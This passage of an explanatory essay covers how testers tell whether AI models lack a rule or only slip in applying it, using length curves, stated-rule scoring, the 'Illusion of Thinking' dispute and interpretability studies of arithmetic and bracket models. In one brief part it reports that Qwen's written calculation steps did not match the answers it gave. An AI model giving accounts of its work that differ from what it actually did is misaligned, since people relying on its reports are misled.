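When a system passes the extreme inputs, a tester can check which explanation applies before relying on the result. If the inputs might be hard only for people, the tester can give them to other systems, including simple ones. If nearly all of those systems pass, the inputs were not a severe test. If the inputs might have been in the training data, the tester can write new ones of the same size. Training a second system without any extreme examples, as Tong and colleagues did, is better still, though few outsiders can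 afford to do this with a large model.

If the extreme inputs might be too far from the border, the tester can move them closer to it without making them smaller. Suppose a balance scale has 50 weights at distance 51 on the left and 49 weights at distance 52 on the right. The torques are 2,550 and 2,548, so the beam tips left, but a system that adds weight and distance gets 101 on both sides and will predict that the beam stays level. A system that passes this test and others like it must be doing something better than adding, even if every problem in its training data was small. In MLRegTest, border pairs lowered accuracy much more than extra length did, which suggests that moving inputs closer to the border often makes a test harder than making them larger does.

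The tester should also try some ordinary inputs, because they take little effort and can quickly expose a system that has only stored the famous cases. Ten random numbers, for example, have a 99.9% chance of catching the threshold program that accepts only 50 and 100. Random inputs are less useful for detecting a wrong rule that nearly always gives the right answer. On the five-peg balance scale, a system that adds weight and distance has about an 18% chance of getting 20 random problems right, but a single problem, such as 3 weights at distance 3 against 1 weight at distance 5, distinguishes it from a system that multiplies them.

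## Whether an error shows a missing rule or a slip in applying it

When a system gets an input wrong, the tester has to decide whether it lacks the rule or slipped in applying it, because a single wrong answer could come from either. An adult who gets one long multiplication wrong has probably miscopied a digit or forgotten a carry, and still knows how to multiply. A child who adds weight and distance on the balance scale, instead of multiplying them, is using the wrong rule, so taking more care would not help.

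### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky introduced the usual terms for this distinction in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). *Competence* is a speaker's knowledge of their language. *Performance* is how they use it in real situations, where limited memory and lapses of attention get in the way. For example, English grammar allows "the rat the cat the dog chased bit died". Most people can't follow this sentence when they hear it, but they can work out with pencil and paper that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died. On Chomsky's account, they know the rule but don't have enough memory to apply it as they listen.

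The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, he argued that people and machines with similar underlying abilities may score differently because researchers give them the task in different ways. For example, a person may see a puzzle as a picture while a model receives it as rows of numbers.

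If a system's defenders could call every error a slip, no error would count against the claim that the system has the rule. To avoid this, they have to say in advance what pattern of errors slips would produce.

A person's slips are partly due to chance, so they may get the same sum right on a second try. But a network that always gives its highest-scoring answer will repeat its mistake every time. For such a system, a slip has to mean an error caused by the load, such as too many steps or too little room for working, that goes away when the load is reduced. An error from a wrong rule should appear wherever that rule and the right one give different answers, however light the load.

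If errors are slips, the simplest prediction is that the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and a slip at one step doesn't affect the others. It then gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*^*n*. Since 35 steps are seven sets of five, the success rate at 35 steps should be the success rate at five steps raised to the seventh power.

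### Addition with a supplied procedure

We can check this prediction against the column-by-column addition test that Barman and colleagues used in their argument about Kripke. They gave each model 100 sums of each length, with one step per digit.

| Model | Correct at 5 digits | Predicted at 35 digits | Correct at 35 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 48% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82% | 25% | 0% |

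Both are open models much less capable than the best systems of 2026, and the researchers turned off Qwen's extended reasoning. The results therefore don't show what those systems can do.

Qwen's result is close enough to the prediction that the difference could be due to chance. If its true success rate at five digits were 87%, which is quite possible with only 100 sums, we would expect 38% at 35 digits. Chance can't explain Llama's result. Even if its true rate at five digits were only 72%, the probability of getting all 100 of the long sums wrong would be less than one in 30,000. A complete record of a 35-digit sum would also have fit within the output limit of 7,168 tokens, since it contains about 1,900 digits plus labels.

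Qwen's written steps suggest that it didn't know the whole procedure, although its success rates alone could suggest only occasional slips. The models had to write down the state of the calculation after every step, and only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct sequence of states. Across all lengths up to 50 digits, Qwen correctly removed the digits it had finished with more than 99.9% of the time. But its new carry was right only 49.4% of the time, about as often as if it had written the same carry at every step, and its new output digit was right 14.2% of the time. The researchers judged each step from the state the model had just written, so one early mistake could not make all the later steps count as wrong.

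For 55900 + 40560, for example, Qwen added a 0 to its output at every step. Its final state would have returned 100000, but it gave the correct answer, 96460. Only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched its final state.

These errors are not occasional slips in a procedure that Qwen was otherwise following. It must have reached most of its correct answers some other way, so its success rate at five digits did not measure how reliably it carried out the steps. A length curve that fits the prediction is therefore weak evidence for slips unless the steps are mostly right too.

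The result doesn't show that Qwen lacks the rule for addition, if "rule" means a function from pairs of numbers to sums. Writing out the states seems to have helped, although most of them were wrong. At 35 digits, Qwen scored 39% with the supplied procedure, 26% when it gave only the answer and 14% when it planned its own steps. Copying out the remaining digits may have helped it keep its place. The other models usually did worse with the procedure than with the better of the other two prompts.

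### Room for working

Another of Barman and colleagues' experiments gives a clearer example of a performance limit. They gave Llama-3.1-8B instructions to apply one to five operations, such as adding, doubling or squaring, to whole numbers from 1 to 9. The model got 99.6% of the individual operations right. On the same instructions, it scored 27.5% when it had to give only the final answer and 97.2% when it was asked to write down each intermediate result. The model could clearly follow the instructions, so the low score showed only how little it could do without written working.

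Their test of formulas is harder to interpret. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of 214 word problems. When it applied these formulas to new problems, it got 181 of the 191 right with the original quantities, but only 90 when the largest quantity in each problem had 13 digits. Llama-3.1-70B's overall success at applying formulas fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote the correct formula more than 85% of the time.

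The formulas were the same in both conditions, so the difficulty was probably in the arithmetic. A control test supports this. When the researchers gave Qwen the large quantities with their labels but did not ask it to use its formula, it scored 45.3%, compared with 43.5% when it used the formula. Some answers marked wrong may also have been good approximations, because the scoring did not accept rounded decimals for fractions such as one third.

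Qwen plausibly had these formulas but failed to apply them, perhaps because it has no general method for multiplying 13-digit numbers. An error in applying one rule can be evidence that the system lacks another rule that the first one depends on, so a tester has to say which rule an error counts against.

### How accuracy falls as the task gets longer

More capable models also depart from the simple prediction about length. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini 2.5 models, without calculators or code, in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. One task was to replace every letter in a string with the next letter of a short alphabet, and another was to add two long numbers. The third was to multiply strings of symbols from quantum physics, which requires using a small multiplication table at each position and tracking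 an overall factor, or *phase*. An answer counted as correct only if every part was right.

If slips are independent, accuracy at task length *N* should follow e^(−β*N*), where β is a constant error rate. The researchers rejected this formula for all 19 combinations of model and task they examined. Accuracy stayed high for longer than the formula predicts and then fell faster. They instead used e^(−β*N*α^(*N*−1)), where α above 1 means the error rate per step rises with task length. Other similarly shaped formulas fitted about as well, so the data don't show exactly how the error rate rises.

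For the steepest of the 19 curves, their formula gives about 89% accuracy at half the length where the model succeeds 50% of the time, and about 5% at one and a half times that length. If slips were independent, accuracy at those lengths would be 71% and 35%. The gentlest curves are much closer to what independent slips would produce.

When adding numbers, the models fell to 50% accuracy at different lengths: 344 digits for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 244 for Claude Sonnet 4, 79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73 for Grok 4. But when replacing letters from a 13-letter alphabet, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 50% at only 21 letters, although this task involves no carrying. The length at which a model starts to fail is therefore a poor measure of how complicated the rule is.

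People also make more mistakes as a task goes on, so we can't infer from these curves that the models lacked the rules. But if we allow the error rate to rise with length, the slip hypothesis can fit almost any falling curve, including Llama's drop from 82% to 0%, so we need a test that could show the hypothesis is false.

Hou and colleagues tested this by splitting the task. They asked models to break the physics strings into pieces, multiply the pieces separately and join the results. If slips were independent, splitting wouldn't help, because two pieces of 50 steps offer as many chances to go wrong as one piece of 100. A model that didn't know the multiplication table would fail on short pieces too. But the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded half the time rose from about 80 positions to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash also improved when the researchers ignored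 the phase, but when they counted it, mistakes in joining the pieces cancelled much of the gain.

This supports the view that Gemini 2.5 Pro knew the rule but became less reliable over long outputs. It doesn't completely rule out a function like quus that matches the rule up to some length and then departs from it, because splitting would help with that too. But if the departure always came at the same length, accuracy would drop all at once, and in these experiments it fell gradually. The gap between the lengths at which accuracy was 80% and 20% was always at least about 0.6 times the length at which it was 50%.

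### Scoring the stated rule as well as the answer

A tester can also ask a system to state the rule it is using. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, did this with 480 puzzles from the ConceptARC collection. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

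The researchers checked whether each stated rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended, an unintended rule that also fitted the examples, or an incorrect rule that did not. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to pick the colour in the middle. The text version of the puzzle represents colours as numbers whose order is not supposed to mean anything. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right answer, but its stated rule was to find the values that appeared least often and choose the second smallest.

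In the tests summarised here, the models could use Python code. People saw only the picture version, and the researchers had no rules from people who gave wrong answers.

| | Right answers with an unintended or incorrect rule | Wrong answers with the intended rule, text version | Wrong answers with the intended rule, picture version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 27% | 9% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 30% | 11% |
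| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 6% | 20% |
| People | 7% | no data | no data |

The first column of figures shows results for models on the text version and people on the picture version. The figure for people may be too low, because the researchers could not classify another 19% of the rules that people gave with right answers.

On the text version, o3 answered 75.6% of the puzzles correctly, slightly more than people's 73% with pictures. When it got a text puzzle wrong, it stated an unintended rule in 52% of cases and an incorrect one in 36%. Its answers matched its stated rules 98% of the time across the text puzzles, so most of its errors came from applying the wrong rule accurately.

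In the picture version, by contrast, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but gave the right answer for only 29.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated the rule for 23.5% and gave the right answer for 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object in slightly the wrong place. A right rule with a wrong answer resembles potemkin understanding, but a model that misreads the size of a grid hasn't necessarily misunderstood the rule.

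The required format affected the scores. Without Python, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60.2% on the text version. Its score rose to 72.5% when Beger and colleagues accepted correct grids written in the wrong format, for example with extra brackets.

A model's stated rule may not be the one it used. Qwen's written steps, for example, led to a different sum from the one it gave. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rules matched the answers more than 90% of the time for every model they checked, which makes such a mismatch less likely but doesn't rule it out. On a smaller set of puzzles, each model gave the same type of rule in all three attempts only 54% to 56% of the time, so one failure to state the intended rule is weak evidence that a model can't find it.

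The comparison with people is not entirely fair either, in Firestone's sense. People given the puzzles as rows of numbers might also use the order of the numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this, but say they are challenging the assumption that a high score on the text version shows humanlike abstraction. The results undermine that assumption, at least for these three models from 2025. They don't show that an unintended rule is a mistake, unless it gives a wrong answer on a new grid.

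### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about missing rules and slips began with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that could be made steadily larger. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves.

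The models' accuracy fell to zero on every puzzle once the puzzle became large enough. As the puzzles neared that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, even though they were far from their limit of 64,000 tokens. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

Ordinary slips would also cause a collapse in accuracy, so a collapse alone doesn't show that a model lacks the rule. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so if slips are independent, it roughly squares the success rate. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at one number of disks would succeed 81% of the time with one more disk, and then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3%. Giving the models the explicit algorithm didn't help, which is also what we would expect if they already knew it and made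 mistakes in carrying it out.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the language model Claude Opus, argues that the failures came from the design of the tests. One of its arguments is that the longer solutions exceed the output limit. If each move takes about 10 tokens, a complete solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and fits within the limit, but a solution for 13 disks does not. The limit can't explain most of the failures, however, because most models collapsed before they reached nine disks, and a solution for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens.

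Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write. In one replication posted on social media, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This explanation fits the drop in the amount of reasoning better than slips do. But writing that the pattern continues does not show that a model could continue it correctly, and Lawsen does not report how often models stopped for this reason.

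Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate the success rate precisely. The result suggests that the models could state the procedure even if they couldn't carry it out at length. But programs for the Tower of Hanoi are a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have memorised one. A better test would change the puzzle, for example by starting with the disks spread over all three pegs, and check whether the models could still write a working program.

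The strongest criticism concerns River Crossing. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three people whenever there were more than three pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains that puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution with a boat of this size. Failing one of these puzzles is not evidence of a slip or a missing rule. Lawsen says that models received zero for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but does not report how often this happened.

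In reply, Shojaee and colleagues restricted their analysis to puzzles with fewer than six pairs and reported that accuracy mostly collapsed from three pairs onwards. Three pairs need only 11 crossings, so slips are a harder way to explain the collapse. Lawsen says that models may make more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi while struggling with shorter planning problems. A model that could make 100 moves without a mistake half the time would get each move right about 99.3% of the time. At that rate, it would complete 11 crossings without a mistake about 93% of the time.

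A crossing in River Crossing must therefore be harder for the models than a move in the Tower of Hanoi. A simple rule gives the next move in the Tower of Hanoi, but in River Crossing the player has to look ahead and reject moves that lead to dead ends. The failures at three pairs suggest that the models had no reliable way to find a plan, which is closer to missing a rule than to a slip in applying one.

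Scores alone can't distinguish a missing rule from a slip in applying it, because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a single unsafe position invalidates a solution to River Crossing. A model that makes one careless mistake on the last crossing gets the same score as one that moves people at random. To tell them apart, a tester would have to record where each solution first goes wrong and check whether the model can finish correctly after restarting from the last safe position.

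### Two scores for the same model

The tools a model can use may also change its score greatly. On the picture version of the ConceptARC puzzles, o3 gave the right answer 5.6% of the time without Python and 29.2% of the time with it. Beger and colleagues think o3 probably did better because it could use Python's image-processing libraries.

o3's failures without Python do not all show that it could not work out the puzzles' rules. It still stated the intended rule for about 30% of those puzzles without Python, compared with 40% when it had Python. With Python, its answers therefore improved much more than its stated rules did.

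Whether the higher score measures the model's own competence depends on the kind of help it gets. Someone who needs paper for a long multiplication still knows how to multiply, because the paper supplies none of the method. Code that only reads the colours from a picture is similar, but code that searched for the rule would be doing part of the task.

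## Whether a look inside predicts behaviour on untried inputs

If researchers can find a network's rule by looking inside it, they should be able to predict its answers to inputs that nobody has tried. They usually check their explanations in other ways, such as disabling part of the network and measuring how much worse it does. These checks use inputs the researchers already have, so they don't test predictions about untried ones.

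### 270 models that passed the same test

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, the researchers trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. The strings to accept were properly nested, so they had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while the strings to reject had unequal numbers. A model could therefore get every answer right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts.

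The models had one, two or three layers and also differed in their random starting weights, the order of the training strings, the number of attention heads and *weight decay*, a training setting that shrinks a network's weights. All of them scored at least 99% on new strings of the same kind as the training strings. The researchers then gave them 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "())(", which a model that only counts brackets will accept.

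Sixty-six models accepted every string, 28 rejected at least 90% of them, and only three rejected them all. The researchers grouped the models by their answers and found one cluster that used bracket counts, another that used nesting, and a small cluster of 18 models that used only the first bracket, accepting a string if it was an opening one.

That shortcut would score only about 75% on ordinary strings, because half of the strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets also begin with an opening bracket. The 18 models must have used something better on ordinary strings. The researchers suspect that the models learned the shortcut early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on strings like those in the training data. A tester who used only ordinary strings would almost certainly have missed the shortcut.

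The scores of the three-layer models varied enormously, and only three models rejected every wrongly nested string, so nearly all the models that judged strings by their nesting had learned the rule only approximately. This conflicts with the researchers' view that the clusters show rule-following is all or nothing.

### An attention pattern that predicts the rule

An *attention head* gives each symbol in a string a weight, which controls how much that symbol contributes to the next stage of the calculation. Using only ordinary strings, the researchers looked at these weights at the end of the string, where the model gives its answer.

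A string breaks the nesting rule at any point where the closing brackets up to that point outnumber the opening ones. In "())(", this happens at the third bracket. In some models, the researchers found a head that gave all of these violations more weight than the other positions, or gave all of them less. They counted a head as tracking the nesting if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

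They predicted that a model with such a head would go by nesting on the new strings, meaning it would reject more than half of them. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head did so. But about a third of the models that went by nesting had no such head, so its absence was a much weaker sign of how a model would behave. Two-layer models tended to go by nesting anyway, which makes the 96% less impressive. Even so, models with a tracking head generally scored higher than those without one that had the same number of layers and the same weight decay.

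The researchers also compared this method with a prediction from the training settings alone. They scored each method by how often it ranked a model that went by nesting above one that did not, so guessing would score 50%. When they chose the test models at random, the heads scored 85% and the training settings 95%. When the test models came from a combination of depth and weight decay that the other models lacked, the heads scored 73% and the training settings 54%. Someone who has already trained and tested many similar models may therefore learn more from the training settings than from looking inside. Looking inside helps more when the settings are unfamiliar, although 73% is only a modest success.

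The researchers tried the same idea on 79 small language models that turn statements into questions. "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, rather than the main one, will begin with "Doesn't". Both rules fit all the training sentences. In 59 of the models, the researchers found a head that gave a lot of weight to the main verb's auxiliary. Their reported rates imply that 45 of these 59 models chose the main auxiliary on the new sentences, as did 8 of the other 20. Predicting each model's rule from whether it had such a head would therefore be right for 57 of the 79 models, compared with 53 for predicting the main auxiliary every time without looking inside.

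### A pattern can predict a rule and work against it

A fever is a sign of infection even though it helps the body fight it. Something similar happened in the bracket models. The researchers tested whether the heads helped to carry out the nesting rule by forcing every head to give equal weight to all earlier symbols. This is a form of *ablation*, which means disabling part of a network.

Some heads always gave more weight to the violations. Models with these heads got worse at rejecting wrongly nested strings after the ablation, as we would expect if the heads help to apply the rule. Other heads gave more weight to violations only if the string ended on one, and otherwise to the positions without violations. None of the new strings ends on a violation, because each has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so these heads gave more weight to the positions without violations. Models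 with these heads were also more likely than others to judge strings by nesting, but they got better at rejecting wrongly nested strings when the researchers disabled their attention.

This reversal appears only when the researchers sort the heads by what they do on the new strings. When they sorted them by behaviour on ordinary strings, which is all a tester would have when predicting, ablation tended to make models with either kind of head worse at nesting. One reason may be that a quarter of the heads that switched between violations and other positions on ordinary strings consistently favoured violations on the new ones. The reversal also didn't occur in the question-forming models, where disabling the relevant heads changed almost nothing. The reversal therefore shows that a pattern can predict a rule while working against it, but it doesn't show that this is common.

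The ablation results are a more general problem for testing explanations on ordinary inputs. Disabling attention lowered accuracy on ordinary bracket strings by only 0.6% on average, but it substantially changed many models' answers to the new strings. The two effects had a correlation of only 0.24. The researchers suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that work on ordinary strings and fail on unfamiliar ones. If so, a part of a network can seem unimportant in every ordinary test and still determine what the network does with an edge case.

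### Predicting whether a single answer is right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether each of a language model's answers was right, rather than which rule the model followed overall. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One task resembles the threshold rule because the model has to say whether a price lies between two limits. Earlier researchers had found that a model can solve this by comparing the price with each limit and combining the results.

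Huang and colleagues check an answer using what they call *counterfactual simulation*. They find the internal activity that should carry the result of one of these comparisons. They then copy it into the model while it works on other questions it has already answered correctly, and see whether its output changes as the known method requires. If it does, they predict that the answer they are checking is right.

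When they replaced the dollar signs with lira signs, the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. They then took equal numbers of right and wrong answers and measured how often each method ranked a right answer above a wrong one. Counterfactual simulation did so 85.6% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the model's own confidence in its answers. A classifier trained on the activity at the end of the prompt scored 62.7%, down from 95.5% on prices in dollars. It had apparently learned to recognise something that accompanied right answers only when the prices were in dollars.

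Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of ten such changes, which included spelling mistakes, translation and rephrasing. It had little advantage on multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where researchers have a very incomplete account of how the model chooses an answer. The method therefore works best where someone has already discovered what the model does.

The method also requires running the model on the new input. A user could use it to decide whether to trust an answer they have just received, but a tester could not use it to list in advance the inputs on which the model will fail. By contrast, the attention heads in the bracket study allowed a prediction before anyone tried the new strings. Most of the changes that Huang and colleagues made also had no bearing on the right answer, so the results don't show how well the method would work on border inputs, such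 as a price just above the limit.

### Two accounts of how language models add

Researchers have looked inside language models more often for arithmetic than for most other tasks, and their accounts of what they found differ. Many of these models read any whole number up to several hundred as a single unit, so they don't see its digits separately and can't add column by column. They also answered without written working.

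*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models, including Llama3-8B, and concluded that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce most of the right answers, and 91% of these neurons fitted at least one pattern from a list of simple ones. For example, one neuron responds to subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it makes the model more likely to output a number in that range. For 226 − 68, this neuron and many others each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest.

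When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons that fitted a given pattern, accuracy on problems matching that pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. This is good evidence that the model uses the patterns, but they are not much help in predicting its mistakes. In a comparison of 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong, more of the neurons matched the wrong ones, on average. The neurons gave the correct answer slightly more support when the model got it right, but the average difference is too small to predict which problems the model will miss.

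In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as well as Llama3.1-8B, and described a single procedure. On their account, the model represents a number by its position along a line and on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10 records the last digit, so 7, 17 and 27 fall at the same point on it. To add two numbers, the model combines their positions to find the position of the sum, much as the Clock networks do in modular addition.

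They tested this by replacing GPT-J's internal activity for a number with an approximation built from the line and the four circles. The approximation restored most of the effect of the original activity. It worked less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the model must also store something about numbers that the approximation leaves out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark think all three models use the same algorithm, but on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. So we can't tell how accurately a model will add just from knowing which algorithm it uses.

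### Adding six months to August

The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identifies 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that do much of its addition. Disabling them lowered accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons of that type in the layer lowered it only to 86%. One of the 28 responds when an even number is added to an odd one, and another responds to two even numbers. Someone who studied either neuron alone would probably call it a heuristic. But the 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the neurons in each group together indicate the sum's position on a circle with that period.

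The model uses the same neurons to answer questions about the calendar. To find the month six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activity from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 14.

Llama got 82% of the month questions right for steps of up to a year, and most of its errors came when it had to go past December. A researcher could easily have predicted otherwise from earlier work, which had shown that the model arranges the months in a circle. That suggests that it counts around a circle of 12, which would make going past December no harder than any other step, just as wrapping around to 0 was no harder for the modular-addition network. But the model doesn't use the circle to add. Finding a suitable structure is therefore weak evidence about new inputs until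 someone shows that the model's answers depend on it.

Feucht and colleagues could also locate some of the errors. On month questions that the model got wrong, the copied activity still produced the correct sum (30 for "20 months after October") in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. A tester who saw only the model's answers could not have told which step had failed.

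### Different methods for different lengths

A model may use different methods for different inputs. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, tested the small model Gemma-2-2b on sums of numbers with one to eight digits. They found that it relied on different attention heads depending on whether the numbers had equal lengths, one had a single digit, or neither was true. Accuracy also depended on the order of the numbers, as it did in Yan and colleagues' tests of larger models.

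If these are different methods, success on one type of sum is weak evidence of success on the others. Accuracy fell more slowly with length when one number had a single digit, so a tester who used only sums such as 48,201,736 + 5 would overestimate the model's accuracy on other sums. But Sun and colleagues compared only attention heads, because they assumed that the other layers mainly retrieve facts. In the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, attention heads mostly moved the numbers into position, and the other layers did the arithmetic. Gemma might therefore use different heads to bring different kinds of numbers to the same adding mechanism. Sun and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary.

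An account of a model's internal workings is most useful to a tester when it identifies the inputs on which the model will fail. Suppose a model writes a sum from left to right and checks only the next column for a carry. It correctly gives 399 for 147 + 252. For 147 + 253, the tens digits again add up to 9, so the model writes 3 for the hundreds. But the units carry, which raises the tens to 10, and the model's answer is 300 instead of 400. Anyone who knew this method could produce many more pairs of similar sums in which the model gets one right and the other wrong.

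Ordinary tests with long enough numbers would also expose this method. It gets about one column in 20 wrong, so it would get fewer than 1% of random 100-digit sums right. *Sketchpad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, all set to reason at length, each solved 20 out of 20 sums of that size. At 1,000 digits, they solved 19, 17 and 9 out of 20. These models can't be relying on a one-column look ahead when they reason at length. Their scores don't show what they do instead, and we can't assume that they work like the much smaller models whose internals researchers have studied.

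### Whether enough heuristics amount to a rule

Nikankin and colleagues contrast a bag of heuristics with a robust algorithm, but a set of simple patterns can also give the right answer to every sum in a limited range. For 38 + 57, one pattern might show that the answer is odd, another that it is a multiple of 5, and a third that it lies in the nineties. Only 95 fits all three. If the model had such patterns for every possible remainder and every group of ten, and always combined them correctly, it would get the right answer to all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100.

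Such a model would satisfy someone who judges by behaviour. It is harder to dismiss than a lookup table because each pattern applies to hundreds of sums, and together the patterns can produce answers to sums that never appeared in training. The 28 neurons in Llama also suggest that a list of heuristics may turn out, on closer study, to be the parts of a procedure.

The difference between a bag of heuristics and a general procedure matters for larger numbers. A pattern that identifies numbers in the nineties does not help with 1,095, so a model that relies on such patterns needs new ones for size each time the numbers get longer. Column addition needs only the same 200 single-step cases, however long the numbers are. A model whose heuristics cover its whole domain therefore has the rule for that domain, but there is no reason to expect the model to succeed outside it.

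A bag of heuristics can also have borders that the rule lacks. For example, the neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 creates borders at 150 and 180. These borders may cause no errors if the neurons overlap enough, but a tester has to look inside the model to know where the borders are.

### Two explanations of the same multiplication

Researchers can disagree about how a small network works even when it gets every answer right. One example is a network trained to take two shuffles of five cards and name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The 120 possible shuffles form what mathematicians call a *group*, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Combining two shuffles in this way is called "multiplying" them.

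According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), such a network represents each shuffle as a matrix (a square table of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and compares the result with the matrix for each possible answer. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) explains these networks in terms of *cosets*, which are sets of related members of the group. For example, the 24 shuffles that move the first card to third place form a coset. On this account, the network works out which cosets the answer belongs to and chooses the shuffle that fits them best.

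A simple version of each method shows why they are hard to tell apart. We can write a shuffle as a five-by-five matrix, with a 1 for each card's move from its old place to its new one and 0 everywhere else. The usual way to compare two such matrices counts the cards that both shuffles put in the same place. In the coset method, each card's destination defines a coset, so counting the cosets that two shuffles share gives the same number. Both methods give the right answer a score of 5 and every wrong answer 3 or less.

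Chughtai and colleagues tested their account of one network trained on shuffles of five objects. Removing the part of the output that the account identified made the loss very large, and keeping only that part made the loss smaller than it was originally. Such results usually support an explanation, but these could not rule out the coset method, because a network that used cosets could produce the same part of the output. The account also explained only 59% of the variation in the network's scores for possible answers, compared with at least 95% in their networks for modular addition.

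Disabling a single coset mechanism might not settle the question either. If a network using the simple coset method lost every part that tracks the first card, it would still get every answer right, because the positions of the other four cards determine the position of the first.

The dispute doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what the network will answer, because both explanations predict the same answers and a computer can try all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. To choose between the explanations, researchers have to compare them with the network's intermediate steps, where one predicts products of matrices and the other predicts neurons that respond the same way to every member of a coset.
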